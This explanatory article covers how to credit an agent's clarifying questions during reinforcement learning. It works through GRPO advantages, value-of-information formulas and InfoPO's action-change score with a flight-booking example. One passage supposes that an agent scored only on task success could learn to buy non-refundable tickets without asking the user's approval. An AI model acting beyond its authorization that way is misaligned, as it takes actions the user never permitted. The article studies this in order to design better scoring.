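# Testing whether an agent's questions were worth asking during reinforcement learning

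## Why an agent's questions need testing during training

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task in several steps, such as searching, calling software tools, filling in forms and exchanging messages with the user. The user's request often leaves something out. *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "book me a flight next week", which names no day, departure airport or budget. The agent can fill such gaps by guessing or by asking. Reinforcement learning is one way to teach it which to do. The agent attempts many tasks, each attempt receives a score, and training makes the behaviour in the better-scoring attempts more likely. But the score usually comes at the end and covers the whole attempt, so a high score does not show whether a question along the way helped.

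### The training setting

An episode starts from an incomplete request. The hidden goal is what the user wants. The training environment contains the full goal, but the agent is given only the part stated in the request. The agent chooses each output using its policy, which here is a language model whose weights training adjusts. The policy's input is the history, which is everything the agent has seen and done so far in the episode. Its output may be a question to the user, a tool call or a final answer.

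Training takes far more episodes than real people would sit through, so a model that knows the hidden goal plays the user and answers the agent's questions. *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides eight environments for training and testing agents with simulated users, including one for booking travel. In the travel environment, the agent can message the user, search for options, or submit an answer. A language model writes the user's replies, but fixed rules determine whether the agent has completed the task, so the conversation can vary while the scoring stays reproducible.

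Designers differ in how much freedom they give the simulated user. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) uses the model GPT-4o as the user, tells it the user's true intent, and never updates it during training. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) uses a script instead. The agent has to work out which object in a shop a customer means, and the script returns the true value of whatever attribute the agent asks about. A scripted user cannot misunderstand a question, so failures are easier to trace to the agent, but the exchange is less like one with a person.

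A continuation is the rest of an episode, generated by the policy from a given point. The policy samples its outputs at random, so two continuations from the same history will usually differ. In *CLEAT*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assume an environment that can restart repeatedly from the same history and hidden goal, and they acknowledge that live interactions rarely allow this. This difference is a large part of why training is a good place to examine questions. During training, the environment has the correct result and can restart from the same point, and neither is normally possible once the agent is working for real users.

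### Two flights

Huang and colleagues illustrate the problem with two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers teaches the agent something true about the user but does not help it choose a flight. The agent could choose if it asked what time the user has to arrive by.

Suppose the agent must book either the early flight or the late one, and assigns a probability of 0.7 to the user needing the early one. It can book immediately or first ask for the arrival deadline. A user with a morning deadline needs the early flight, while a user who is free until the evening wants the late one and would count the early one as a mistake. The right booking scores 1, the wrong one scores 0, and for now asking carries no penalty. If the agent books without asking, its best choice is the early flight, which will be right for seven users in ten if the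 agent's probability is accurate.

### Scoring a group of attempts

Many of the training methods in this field build on Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced for training models on mathematical problems. The policy makes several attempts at the same task, and the method rates each attempt against the others. If an attempt earns reward r, and the group's rewards have mean m and standard deviation s, then the attempt's advantage is

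A = (r − m) / s.

Training raises the probability of what the agent wrote in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it in attempts with a negative one. In the version that scores only the final result, every token (word fragment) in an attempt receives the same advantage. Khebour and Krishnaswamy apply GRPO to conversations by treating the whole interaction as one long output, so the agent's question, tool calls and closing message all receive the same advantage.

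Take a user with a morning deadline, and let the agent make four attempts at the booking.

| Attempt | What the agent did | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asked for the deadline, then booked the early flight | 1 | +0.58 |
| 2 | Booked the early flight at once | 1 | +0.58 |
| 3 | Asked which airline the user prefers, then booked the early flight | 1 | +0.58 |
| 4 | Asked for the deadline, chose the early flight, entered the wrong date | 0 | −1.73 |

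The mean reward is 0.75. The squared distances from the mean are 0.0625 three times and 0.5625 once. Their average is 0.1875, and its square root, about 0.43, is the standard deviation. Each success gets 0.25 / 0.43, or about +0.58, and the failure gets −0.75 / 0.43, or about −1.73.

Training on this group makes the airline question more likely. The deadline question occurs twice, once with +0.58 and once with −1.73, so on balance the group makes it less likely. Both changes are in the wrong direction, even though the method's arithmetic is correct and every reward is accurate.

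### What the final reward leaves open

Attempt 3 went well, but the airline question had no part in it. The deadline question in attempt 1 was sensible, but it also changed nothing, because this user needed the early flight and the agent would have booked it anyway. Huang and colleagues make the general point that a question may come before a success that the same agent would have reached without asking. Suppose the agent always asks for the deadline, heeds the answer and succeeds with ten users out of ten. Seven of those successes would have come without the question, and the final rewards alone do not show which seven.

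In attempt 4, the agent asked the right question and understood the reply, but then mistyped a date. Kong and colleagues call such cases "honorable failures", where the agent questions correctly but fails in execution. GRPO with a final reward gives the agent no credit for its questioning in these cases.

Final rewards still carry some information about questions. Agents also make mistakes with dates in attempts without a question, and over many groups these mistakes tend to even out. Among users who need the late flight, attempts that ask for the deadline will mostly succeed and attempts that book the early flight at once will fail, so GRPO credits the question correctly. Given enough varied attempts, GRPO should favor the useful question overall, but training often does not produce enough of these attempts.

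A policy that always books the early flight without asking succeeds in all four attempts when the user needs the early flight, and fails in all four when the user needs the late one. In both cases, every attempt's reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero. Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026) also point out this property of GRPO in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*. The agent fails three users in ten and gets no signal from those failures, because no attempt in the group asked the question that would have prevented them. Groups with identical rewards are common in practice. In the first phase of training two small open models, Kong and colleagues found that such groups made up between 31 and 42 per cent of the total on two sets of tasks, and between 76 and 81 per cent on a third, which consists of long customer-service conversations.

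An agent may also ignore the replies to its questions. An informative question then earns no more reward than an idle one, so training does not favor it. An agent that asks mostly idle questions, in turn, gets little practice in using good answers. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how each weakness preserves the other, and reports training runs in which the reward rose while the agent's questions became no more informative. A rising reward is therefore weak evidence that an agent is learning to ask better questions.

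An agent's questions are harder to evaluate in longer tasks. Zhao and colleagues describe a travel agent that has to inspect a reservation, ask about missing preferences, compare options and get the user's authorisation before changing the booking. Along the way, it may ask an excellent question, make an error and later repair it. The final reward gives all three steps the same advantage. The credit problem for questions is how to divide credit for a result among the steps that led to it when the only measurement covers them all together.

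### Asking without need, and not asking when needed

A policy trained on such a signal can learn to ask questions that do not help it, or to stop asking questions that would. Under the reward that Khebour and Krishnaswamy chose, both errors lower the agent's average score. Their agent gains 1 for naming the right object, loses 1 for naming a wrong one, and loses 0.1 for every question. Suppose two objects fit the customer's words and one question would separate them. Guessing is right half the time and earns 0 on average, while asking and then answering correctly earns 0.9. If only one object fits, answering at once earns 1 and asking first earns 0.9. Skipping a needed question therefore lowers the average score by 0.9, and asking an unneeded one lowers it by 0.1. In the flight example, where questions carry no penalty, an agent that asks about airlines before every booking scores the same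 as one that books at once, so the reward does not discourage asking.

An agent that fails to ask a question can waste a lot of work. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) imagine an agent that takes thirty actions to build a table for a quarterly report before it finds out that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. The error can also go unnoticed. Li and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" about a table with figures for both 2018 and 2019. If the model picks a year without asking, it returns a plausible number that the user may have no reason to doubt.

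*LHAW* (Pu et al., 2026) gives working definitions of two kinds of unneeded question for reviewing an agent's record. A question is unnecessary if the task prompt already contains the information, and redundant if the agent has already asked the same thing or something very close to it. A reviewer can apply both definitions by reading the text. But these checks would miss the question about airlines, since the request never mentioned an airline. That question is unneeded because no possible answer would change the booking, and a reviewer can't tell that from the wording of the request.

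Both failures occur in current practice, sometimes in the same model. When Li and colleagues prompted an untrained model to decide for itself whether to ask, it asked on 41 per cent of the clear queries and only 33 per cent of the ambiguous ones. Training does not reliably fix this. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) reports on models trained to recover details that the experimenters had removed from a request. It tested them with the number of questions fixed to match the number of missing details, and again with the model choosing when to stop. When they could choose, models questioning a patient simulated user stopped before they had all the available information. A model trained with patient users obtained about 1.9 fewer answers per task than it did with the fixed number of questions, and a model trained with impatient users obtained about 4.8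 fewer.

Counting an agent's questions is an obvious but limited way to look for these failures. Gulati and colleagues gave three commercial models, all since superseded, a hundred sessions each on tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 per cent of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The researchers call GPT-5.2 an over-clarifier and Gemini 3 Flash an under-clarifier. The under-clarifier label is easier to defend, because every task lacked some information. Although the agent could have managed some of the tasks without asking, a rate of 52 per cent does not by itself show that any given question was unnecessary. Similarly, an agent that asks fewer questions as training goes on may have learned to do without unneeded ones, or it may have stopped asking useful ones.

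### Four comparisons

Telling these cases apart requires comparing what happened after a question with what would have happened without the question or without its answer. Four tests make or approximate this comparison in different ways.

The action-change test compares the probabilities the policy assigns to its next action when the history contains the user's answer and when a placeholder replaces it. Kong and colleagues' training method, InfoPO, uses this measure. The result-likelihood test compares the probability a model assigns to the known correct result with and without the answer. The paired-continuation test, on which Huang and colleagues built CLEAT, continues the episode from the same history with and without the question and compares the final scores. Of the four tests, it is the closest to what decision theorists call the value of information. The uncertainty-tracking test covers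 many tasks instead of a single question, and checks whether the agent asks more often as its measured chance of succeeding alone falls.

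## What a question is worth

All four tests depend on some notion of what makes a question helpful, and decision theorists developed one long before language models existed. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer, in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), and Ronald Howard, in *Information Value Theory* (1966), treated information as something a decision maker can buy, and should buy only if it improves the decision by more than it costs.

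Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write out the definition for an agent that talks to a user. The agent does not know the user's goal θ, but it assigns a probability b(θ) to each possible goal. U(θ, a) is the score for taking action a when the goal is θ. If the agent acts at once, the best score it can expect is

V(b) = max_a Σ_θ b(θ) U(θ, a).

If it asks question q first, each possible reply y leads to revised probabilities b_y, and the agent can choose a different action for each reply. Before asking, it can therefore expect

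V_post(b, q) = Σ_y p(y | q, b) V(b_y).

The value of information is V_post(b, q) − V(b). The net value also subtracts the cost of asking, c:

NetVoI(q) = V_post(b, q) − V(b) − c.

In the flight example, the agent gives a probability of 0.7 to the user having a morning deadline.

| What the agent does | Score if the deadline is in the morning (0.7) | Score if the user is free until evening (0.3) | Expected score |
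|---|---|---|---|
| Books the early flight | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Books the late flight | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Asks for the deadline, then books to suit | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

The deadline question is worth 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3. If the penalty for asking is 0.1, as it is for Khebour and Krishnaswamy's agent, the net value is 0.2. An agent that was 95 per cent sure of a morning deadline would gain only 0.05 from the answer, so it should book without asking. Asking breaks even when the agent is 90 per cent sure.

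Before costs, the value of information is never negative for a decision maker who uses it well. *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (Poh and Horvitz, 1996) proves this with an argument that the table illustrates. Without an answer, the agent has to pick one row for all users. A full answer lets it pick the best entry in each column, which can't give a lower total than any single row.

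Poh and Horvitz also point out that Howard defined the value slightly differently, as the highest price the decision maker would pay for the information. That price equals the difference in expected utility only for someone who is risk-neutral, who values a guaranteed 0.7 the same as a 70 per cent chance of 1. An agent trained to raise its average score meets this condition if the environment subtracts the penalty for asking from that same score.

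### Expected value and realised gain

The gain of 0.3 is an average over users. For a user with a morning deadline, the answer confirms the booking the agent would have made anyway, so the realised gain is 0, or −0.1 after the penalty for asking. For a user who is free until evening, the answer turns a failure into a success, so the realised gain is 1, or 0.9 after the penalty. The average after the penalty is 0.7 × (−0.1) + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.2, which matches the net value calculated earlier.

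So in seven episodes out of ten, the question achieves nothing and slightly lowers the reward, even though the agent was right to ask it every time. A question can also raise the reward when the agent was wrong to ask it. An agent that is correctly 95 per cent sure of a morning deadline loses 0.05 on average by asking, but with one user in twenty it gains 0.9 and the question seems justified.

One episode therefore cannot show whether asking was a good decision, and a few more may not be enough either. In five episodes, there is a 17 per cent chance that every user has a morning deadline, which would make the deadline question seem useless all five times. The problem is worse for questions that guard against rare but serious mistakes. A fair assessment has to average over the different users who could have produced the same history, and Huang and colleagues define the value of a question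 as this kind of average.

### Information that does not improve the decision

One way to measure a question's worth is by how much the agent learns from it. The standard measure of this is information gain, the expected fall in entropy, which measures uncertainty. A fair coin flip has an entropy of log 2, or one bit, and a variable with K equally likely values has an entropy of log K.

Huang and colleagues give a small example in which information gain ranks a useless question above a useful one. The user's goal has two independent parts, X and W. X is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and W takes one of K equally likely values, with K greater than 2. The agent scores 1 if it predicts X correctly and 0 otherwise. Learning W yields log K of information, which is 10 bits when K = 1,024, but the expected score stays at one half because the agent still has to guess X. Learning X yields only log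 2, or 1 bit, but raises the expected score to 1.

The airline question works like the question about W. Poh and Horvitz prove in general that learning a variable has zero value if the variable has no bearing on the outcome once the action is fixed. But even a relevant answer can be worth nothing. Suppose the agent asks whether the trip is for business, and 80 per cent of business travellers have a morning deadline against 60 per cent of holidaymakers, with equal numbers of each. The agent learns something about the deadline from the reply, but the early flight is the better choice in both cases, so the question has zero value because neither reply would change the booking. Poh and Horvitz also show that if one fact matters only through another, learning the first is never worth more than learning the second. If the purpose of the trip matters only because of the deadline, the agent does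 at least as well to ask about the deadline, provided both questions cost the same.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) shows that the value of information equals information gain in the special case where asking is free, acting reveals nothing, and the task score is replaced by the logarithm of the probability the agent assigns to the true goal. An agent that maximises information gain therefore acts as if its only aim were to know the user's goal.

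The difference shows up in experiments. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared their method, REVOIR, with a version of it that pursues information gain, on ambiguous factual questions with answers graded from 0 to 1. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR reached its best grade of 0.553 with 5.6 questions per task. The information-gain version asked up to nine and never exceeded 0.540. The gap is small, but the extra questions did not improve the answers. Huang and colleagues used each measure to choose which questions an agent should try out during training, and estimated value gave better results than information gain in all six settings they tested. In two of the six, customer service for an airline and for a telecoms company, choosing by information gain did worse than having no guidance, by 3.3 and 2.0 percentage points. They suggest that informative questions may have used up turns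 that the agent needed for the task itself.

### The agent that has to use the answer

The classical definition assumes a decision maker who always takes the best action given what it knows, which a language model in the middle of training often fails to do. Huang and colleagues therefore define a policy-relative value called residual query value. It is the expected score if the agent asks the question and then continues with its current policy, minus the expected score if it just continues with that policy. The second score already reflects any questions the agent would go on to ask by itself, so a question it was about to ask anyway has little or no residual value.

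The same deadline question has a different value for each of three agents, all of which would book the early flight if they did not ask.

| What the agent does with the answer | Expected score after asking | Value of the question | Value after a cost of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always books the flight that suits the deadline | 1.0 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Ignores the answer and books the early flight | 0.7 | 0 | −0.1 |
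| Books the right flight 60 per cent of the time | 0.6 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

The second agent receives the same information as the first and gains nothing from it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove that this holds for any agent that takes the same action whatever the answer. The revised probabilities, averaged over all possible answers, equal the original ones, so a fixed action has the same expected score as before.

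The third agent would have done better not to ask. This is consistent with the proof that information never hurts, because the proof assumes that the decision maker picks the best action after each reply. An agent that gets confused by a reply or loses track of the task during the exchange does not meet that assumption.

An imperfect agent can still benefit from asking if it can check its work. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues consider an agent that drafts K actions after the reply and takes the one it rates best. In the simplest version of their result, each draft is wrong with probability at most δ, independently of the others, so all K are wrong with probability at most δ^K. The agent in the last row has δ = 0.4. With two drafts, at least one is right with probability 1 − 0.4² = 0.84, and the question is now worth 0.14 before costs. This assumes the agent can recognise the right booking. A second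 draft also would not help if the agent chose correctly but then mistyped the date.

Policy-relative value also changes during training, even if the question and the history stay the same. Suppose the agent that was right 60 per cent of the time after the answer improves to 90 per cent. The question's value rises from −0.1 to +0.2. If the agent then learns to infer the deadline from other clues and books correctly 85 per cent of the time without asking, the value drops to 0.05, which is too little to justify asking. Huang and colleagues keep their estimates current by running new continuations as the policy changes.

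### Working out the value before asking

An agent serving a real user cannot look up the hidden goal, so it has to estimate the value of a question from its own beliefs. Dong and colleagues do this without training, by prompting a language model for the probabilities in the formula. The model first assigns a probability to each candidate goal, such as each of 15 diseases a patient might have. It then proposes a few questions with a fixed set of possible replies, such as yes or no, and predicts how a user with each candidate goal would reply. For each possible reply, the agent adds the reply to the conversation and prompts the model for new probabilities. The agent then asks the question with the highest net value, or acts if no question has a net value above zero.

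The designers set the scores for answers and the penalty for each question. In the experiments of Dong and colleagues, a correct diagnosis earned 10 and a correct guess in an animal guessing game earned 1, so the same improvement in accuracy was worth ten times as much to the diagnosing agent. In one game and one diagnosis they describe, each question carried a penalty of 0.05. In the game, the value-based agent stopped after eight questions, when it was only 55 per cent confident, because it estimated that another question was worth no more than the penalty. A simpler rule, which keeps asking until confidence reaches 90 per cent, continued to question 17 and named the same animal. In the diagnosis, the simpler rule stopped after nine questions with a wrong answer. The value-based agent still estimated that another question was worth 0.70, so it continued to question 13 and changed its diagnosis.

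Over many games, the method's success depended on the penalty for asking a question. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it beat the best tuned alternative by 0.34 points when the penalty was 0.01 per question and by 1.36 points when it was 0.05. At 0.10, it trailed by 0.90 points. At 0.20, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked questions scored 0. An agent with accurate estimates would not, on average, do worse than one that never asks, so the method probably overvalued its questions when the penalty was high.

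Inaccurate beliefs are a likely cause. Dong and colleagues checked calibration by comparing the model's stated probabilities with how often its top candidate was correct. The match was reasonable for animals and poorer for diseases. In the flight example, if a model reported 95 per cent confidence in a morning deadline when the true frequency was 70 per cent, it would calculate the question's value as 0.05, skip it and miss a net gain of 0.2.

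Nguyen-Hien and colleagues designed REVOIR for requests where no one can list the possible goals in advance. A language model writes several hypotheses about what the user means, five in the experiments on ambiguous questions, and rates each for consistency with the conversation. The ratings, rescaled to add up to 1, serve as probabilities. The model also drafts five questions. It then plays the user, replying to each question under each hypothesis, which makes 25 simulated replies. After each reply it updates the hypotheses, drafts a new answer and rates how well that answer would serve each possible intent. This rating stands in for the true score, which the agent cannot see. REVOIR asks a question if the expected rating after the best question, less the costs, is higher than the expected rating of answering now. (The researchers use "value of information" for the whole expected score after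 the reply instead of the increase, but when the answer ends the episode the comparison leads to the same decision.)

Their method also allows for users who correct mistakes. Suppose the agent can propose the early flight, and a user who needs the late one can reject the proposal, which lowers the reward by 0.1. Proposing first earns 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97, while asking first earns 0.9. The proposal serves the same purpose as a question, but only three users in ten have to respond to it with a correction. REVOIR asked fewer questions when users could correct it. At the most generous limits on message length, and again with Llama-3.1-8B, it asked 5.6 questions per task when its first answer was final. When users could correct that answer, it asked 2.6 questions and received 1.3 corrections. Proposing first is better only when a wrong action is easy to undo, which is often not true of buying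 an airline ticket.

These estimates depend on both the agent's beliefs and its model of the user. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this by having the simulated user dismiss one question in five with replies such as "Just go with your best guess", which REVOIR's internal user model did not anticipate. When the first answer was final, REVOIR still gave better answers than the other methods they compared, on both models they tried. It seems to tolerate some error about the user, although every user in these tests was simulated.

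In training, the environment contains the hidden goal and the correct result. A test can therefore replace many of these guesses with measurements, but it still needs a score.

### The choice of score

Every value in this section depends on U, so changing U can change whether a question was worth asking. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues encountered this with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, the model listed the actors from several versions of the film. The grading rules did not penalise length, so these catch-all answers, given without asking any questions, scored higher than the answers from every method that could ask. Under those rules, finding out which version the user meant was worth very little, though it might be worth more to a user who wanted one name.

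Designers must also choose how to penalize questions. Dong and colleagues apply a fixed penalty per question, which they describe as a first approximation to the effort it takes to answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues penalize length instead. Messages within a word limit, such as 100 words for the agent and 50 for the user, incur no penalty, so the agent can ask a short question about airlines without losing anything. Beyond the limit, the penalty rises, reaching 1 at twice the limit.

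Requests for permission show the largest effect. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that take the initiative, lists four things an agent may ask for: a goal, evidence, a preference or authorization. The survey separates authorization from the agent's beliefs and puts it in a record of what the user has allowed, for what purpose and until when. Only a verified act by the user, such as giving or withdrawing consent, can change the record, so an agent may be 99 per cent sure that the user would agree to a purchase and still not have permission to make it.

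Suppose the agent knows that the user needs the early flight, that the ticket is non-refundable, and that nine in ten users would approve the purchase if asked. The agent won't buy the ticket if the user refuses, and asking reduces its reward by 0.1.

| Scoring rule | Books without asking | Asks for approval first | Net value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right booking scores 1, approved or not | 1.0 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | −0.2 |
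| The right booking scores 1 only if the user approved it | 0 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | +0.8 |

Under the first rule, the request appears worse than useless because it carries a penalty and sometimes leads to a refusal. Under the second, the agent cannot score without it. In either case, the agent learns nothing new about which flight to book, and the request's value comes from the authorization.

The classical formula does not cover this case as it stands, because it takes the best action from the same set before and after the reply. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues state this condition in their proof, which applies only to questions that change the agent's information and leave its available actions alone. A request for permission changes which actions are allowed. If A is the set allowed now and A_y the set allowed after reply y, the value before costs becomes

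Σ_y p(y | q, b) max_{a ∈ A_y} EU(a | b_y) − max_{a ∈ A} EU(a | b),

where EU(a | b) is the expected score of action a under beliefs b. This quantity can be negative even for an ideal decision maker, since a refusal may remove an action that the agent could otherwise have taken.

Work on robots has extended the value of information in a similar direction. *Value of Assistance for Mobile Agents* (Amuzig, Dovrat and Keren, 2023) considers a robot that has become unsure of its position. A helper can either tell the robot where it is or put it back on its route. If the robot is only told where it is, it has to find its own way back and picks up new errors as it goes. Both kinds of help reduce the robot's expected costs, but only the first is purely information, so the paper measures the value of assistance in general.

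A test based only on task success would count the request for approval as a wasted question, and an agent rewarded on that basis could learn to buy tickets without asking. The second scoring rule avoids this by counting an unapproved purchase as a failure.

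## Did the answer change the agent's next action?

The action-change test measures how much the answer altered the probabilities of the agent's next action, so it can detect an agent that asks for the deadline and then books the early flight whatever the answer. It doesn't require knowing the correct result or rerunning any part of the episode. Kong and colleagues use it in InfoPO to give each question its own score.

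Researchers who train agents to communicate had already found that the record of a conversation is not enough to show whether a message affected its recipient. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) trained pairs of agents on simple games in which they could exchange messages before choosing a move. The agents seemed to be communicating, because each message predicted the sender's own next move. The researchers then changed the messages and recalculated the probabilities of the other agent's moves. The message made next to no difference in 89 per cent of cases in games with two moves, and in 99.9 per cent in games with eight. The messages had predicted the sender's moves because the sender's network computed both from the same features. Similarly, when an agent asks a sensible question and then makes a sensible booking, the booking is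 equally weak evidence that the agent used the answer.

### Scoring the same words twice

A language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to every token it might write next. It can also assign probabilities to the tokens of existing text. InfoPO uses these probabilities to score a question in four steps.

1. Take the agent's next action after the user's answer, exactly as the agent wrote it.
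2. Give the policy the real history, including the answer, and record the logarithm of the probability it assigns to each token of that action.
3. Replace the answer with the words "No information found." and record the log-probabilities of the same tokens again.
4. For each token, subtract the log-probability in step 3 from the one in step 2, then average over the tokens.

In symbols, let h be the history before the answer, o the answer, ∅ the placeholder, and y_1 to y_L the tokens of the next action. The score is

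r = (1/L) Σ_k [ log π(y_k | h, o, y_<k) − log π(y_k | h, ∅, y_<k) ],

where π is the policy and y_<k stands for the tokens of the action before the k-th. A positive score means that the answer made the action more likely. InfoPO credits the score to whatever output prompted the reply. This is often a question, but the method treats tool calls in the same way, because tools also return information. The last output of an episode gets no score, since no action follows it.

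A more obvious design would mask the answer, have the agent choose again, and compare the new action with the original. But because the policy samples its actions at random, this comparison can fail to distinguish an agent that uses the answer from one that ignores it. Suppose that without an answer the agent books the early flight with probability 0.7 and the late one with probability 0.3. If it ignores the answer, both actions are independent draws from these probabilities, and they differ 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42 per cent of the time. Now suppose the agent always uses the answer to book the flight that suits the user's deadline, and that 70 per cent of users have a morning deadline and need the early flight. The action chosen without the answer is wrong for 30 per cent of those users and 70 per cent of the others, so the two actions also differ 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42 per cent of the time.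 Comparing more episodes would not separate the two agents.

Scoring fixed tokens removes this noise. If neither the answer nor the placeholder affects the agent, the recorded action has the same probability in both histories, so the score is exactly zero in every episode. The same technique can also compare two models. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) measures how far reinforcement learning moved a policy by using the versions from before and after training to score the action tokens in the same 200 recorded episodes, so both are compared in identical situations.

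Fixed tokens also save computation. The model can process a recorded action in parallel instead of generating a new one token by token, and the simulated user doesn't have to generate any more replies. Kong and colleagues report that training took about 1.6 times as long on average.

### The flight example in numbers

Consider the agent that always books the right flight once it knows the deadline, and treat the booking as a single token. When the answer is masked, the policy gives 0.7 to the early flight and 0.3 to the late one. (An ideal decision maker would always book the early flight in that position, but a policy that samples its outputs does not.)

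For a user with a morning deadline, the answer raises the probability of the early flight from 0.7 to 1, and the score is log(1/0.7) = 0.357. For a user who is free until evening, it raises the probability of the late flight from 0.3 to 1, and the score is log(1/0.3) = 1.204. The logarithms are natural, so scores are in nats (one bit equals 0.693 nats). The mean over users is 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.3 × 1.204 = 0.611 nats.

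A simpler check is whether the policy's most likely action differs with and without the answer. This would flag only the 30 per cent of episodes in which the user is free until evening. Those are the only episodes in which the answer matters to an agent that always takes its most likely action. But without an answer, the sampling agent would book the wrong flight for 30 per cent of users with a morning deadline, so a confirming answer helps it too. It succeeds 58 per cent of the time without answers (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) and always succeeds with them. The simpler check also ignores how much an action's probability changes. It would count a rise from 49 to 51 per cent, but not one from 51 to 99 per cent.

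However, the score does not measure how much the agent gained. If the policy gave the early flight a 99 per cent probability, an answer that made the agent certain to book the late one would score log(1/0.01) = 4.6, while the gain in task score cannot exceed 1. A single score can also be negative. If an answer lowers the probability of the late flight from 0.3 to 0.2 and the agent books it anyway, the score is log(0.2/0.3) = −0.405. A negative score means only that the agent sampled an action that the answer had made less likely, which may or may not have been a mistake.

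### What the average score measures

Kong and colleagues prove that the expected score equals the mutual information between the user's answer and the agent's next action, given the history. Mutual information is the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero when the two are unrelated. In the flight example, the entropy of the booking is 0.611 nats before the answer and zero afterwards, so the mutual information is 0.611 nats, which matches the mean score.

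*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) contains an earlier result of the same form. In it, one agent receives a reward for influencing another, and the expected value of that reward is the mutual information between the two agents' actions. The experimenters tried several other measures of the difference between distributions and found that the choice of measure mattered little.

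The action-change test credits a question only if the answer affects the agent's next action. If the agent asks about airlines and then makes a booking that doesn't depend on the reply, the question scores zero. Information gain could still credit that question, because it measures how much the agent learned about the user's goal.

A further theorem gives a minimum. Suppose the user has one of M equally likely goals, and the agent has to identify the right one with a chance of failure no greater than δ. According to the theorem, the scores over the whole episode must then add up, on average, to at least

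log M − h(δ) − δ log(M − 1),

where h(δ) is the entropy of an event with probability δ. With four possible flights and a failure rate of 10 per cent, the minimum is 1.386 − 0.325 − 0.110 = 0.951 nats. Even taken at face value, this makes a high total necessary for success without making it sufficient. The proof also has a gap, which matters for agents that use an answer later than the next action.

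Both theorems concern an idealised score that differs from the one InfoPO calculates because of the placeholder and the way InfoPO adjusts for action length. The proofs use the log-probability of the entire action, while the algorithm divides it by the number of tokens. If every action had 20 tokens, InfoPO's mean score would be one twentieth of the mutual information. When lengths vary, the two have no fixed ratio.

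### A placeholder is not an average answer

In the proof, the probabilities without the answer are an average over all the answers the user might have given. Seven users in ten would give an answer that leads to the early flight, so the average is 0.7 for early and 0.3 for late. The algorithm instead uses the probabilities the model produces after reading "No information found.", which aren't guaranteed to match that average. The model might treat the phrase as a failed search and try again, or choose its default booking more often.

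Suppose the placeholder leads the policy to give 0.9 to the early flight and 0.1 to the late one. A confirming answer now scores log(1/0.9) = 0.105, a surprising one scores log(1/0.1) = 2.303, and the mean rises from 0.611 to 0.765. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, give the general rule. Replacing the true average distribution p with a stand-in q adds exactly the Kullback–Leibler divergence from one to the other, written KL(p ‖ q), which is zero when the two are the same and positive otherwise:

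mean score = mutual information + KL(p ‖ q).

Here the divergence is 0.7 log(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.1) = 0.154, and 0.611 + 0.154 = 0.765.

Since the added term is never negative, a poor placeholder inflates the mean. Such a placeholder can also give a positive score to answers that the agent ignored. For example, an agent that chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 after every real answer, but 0.9 and 0.1 after the placeholder, scores 0.154 on average although no answer influenced it. Lowe and colleagues warned about this problem for agents that receive messages as numbers. Setting a message to zero gives the network an unfamiliar input, which may change its behaviour even if the message had no useful information.

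Kong and colleagues tested whether the wording of the placeholder matters. Their default had a mean score of 0.207, compared with 0.193 for the phrase "Empty observation.", 0.220 for random tokens, and 0.205 for a filler token repeated to the average length of a reply. All three alternatives were within 7 per cent of the default, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

This is good evidence that the average score does not depend much on the wording. It is weak evidence about individual questions, because two placeholders can give the same mean and still rank answers in opposite orders, as the flight example shows.

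| Probabilities when the answer is masked (early / late) | Score of a confirming answer | Score of a surprising answer | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 / 0.3, the true average | 0.357 | 1.204 | 0.611 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.765 |
| 0.425 / 0.575 | 0.856 | 0.553 | 0.765 |

Comparing means would show no difference between the last two rows, even though during training one placeholder would give more credit to questions whose answers changed the agent's first choice, and the other to questions whose answers confirmed it. A stronger check would be to score the same turns with each placeholder and see whether the scores agree on each turn. The check should also compare the placeholders with the true average, since all four might be wrong in the same direction.

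The direct remedy is to calculate the average, as Lowe and colleagues do in their games by going through every possible message and weighting each by the probability that the sender would choose it. Nobody can list every reply a user might write, but a training environment could sample replies to the same question from simulated users with different hidden goals, as long as those goals fit the conversation so far. Poole and colleagues give two ways to estimate the average from such a sample. Including the actual reply tends to underestimate the mutual information, and leaving it out tends to overestimate it, so the true value lies between the expected values of the two estimates.

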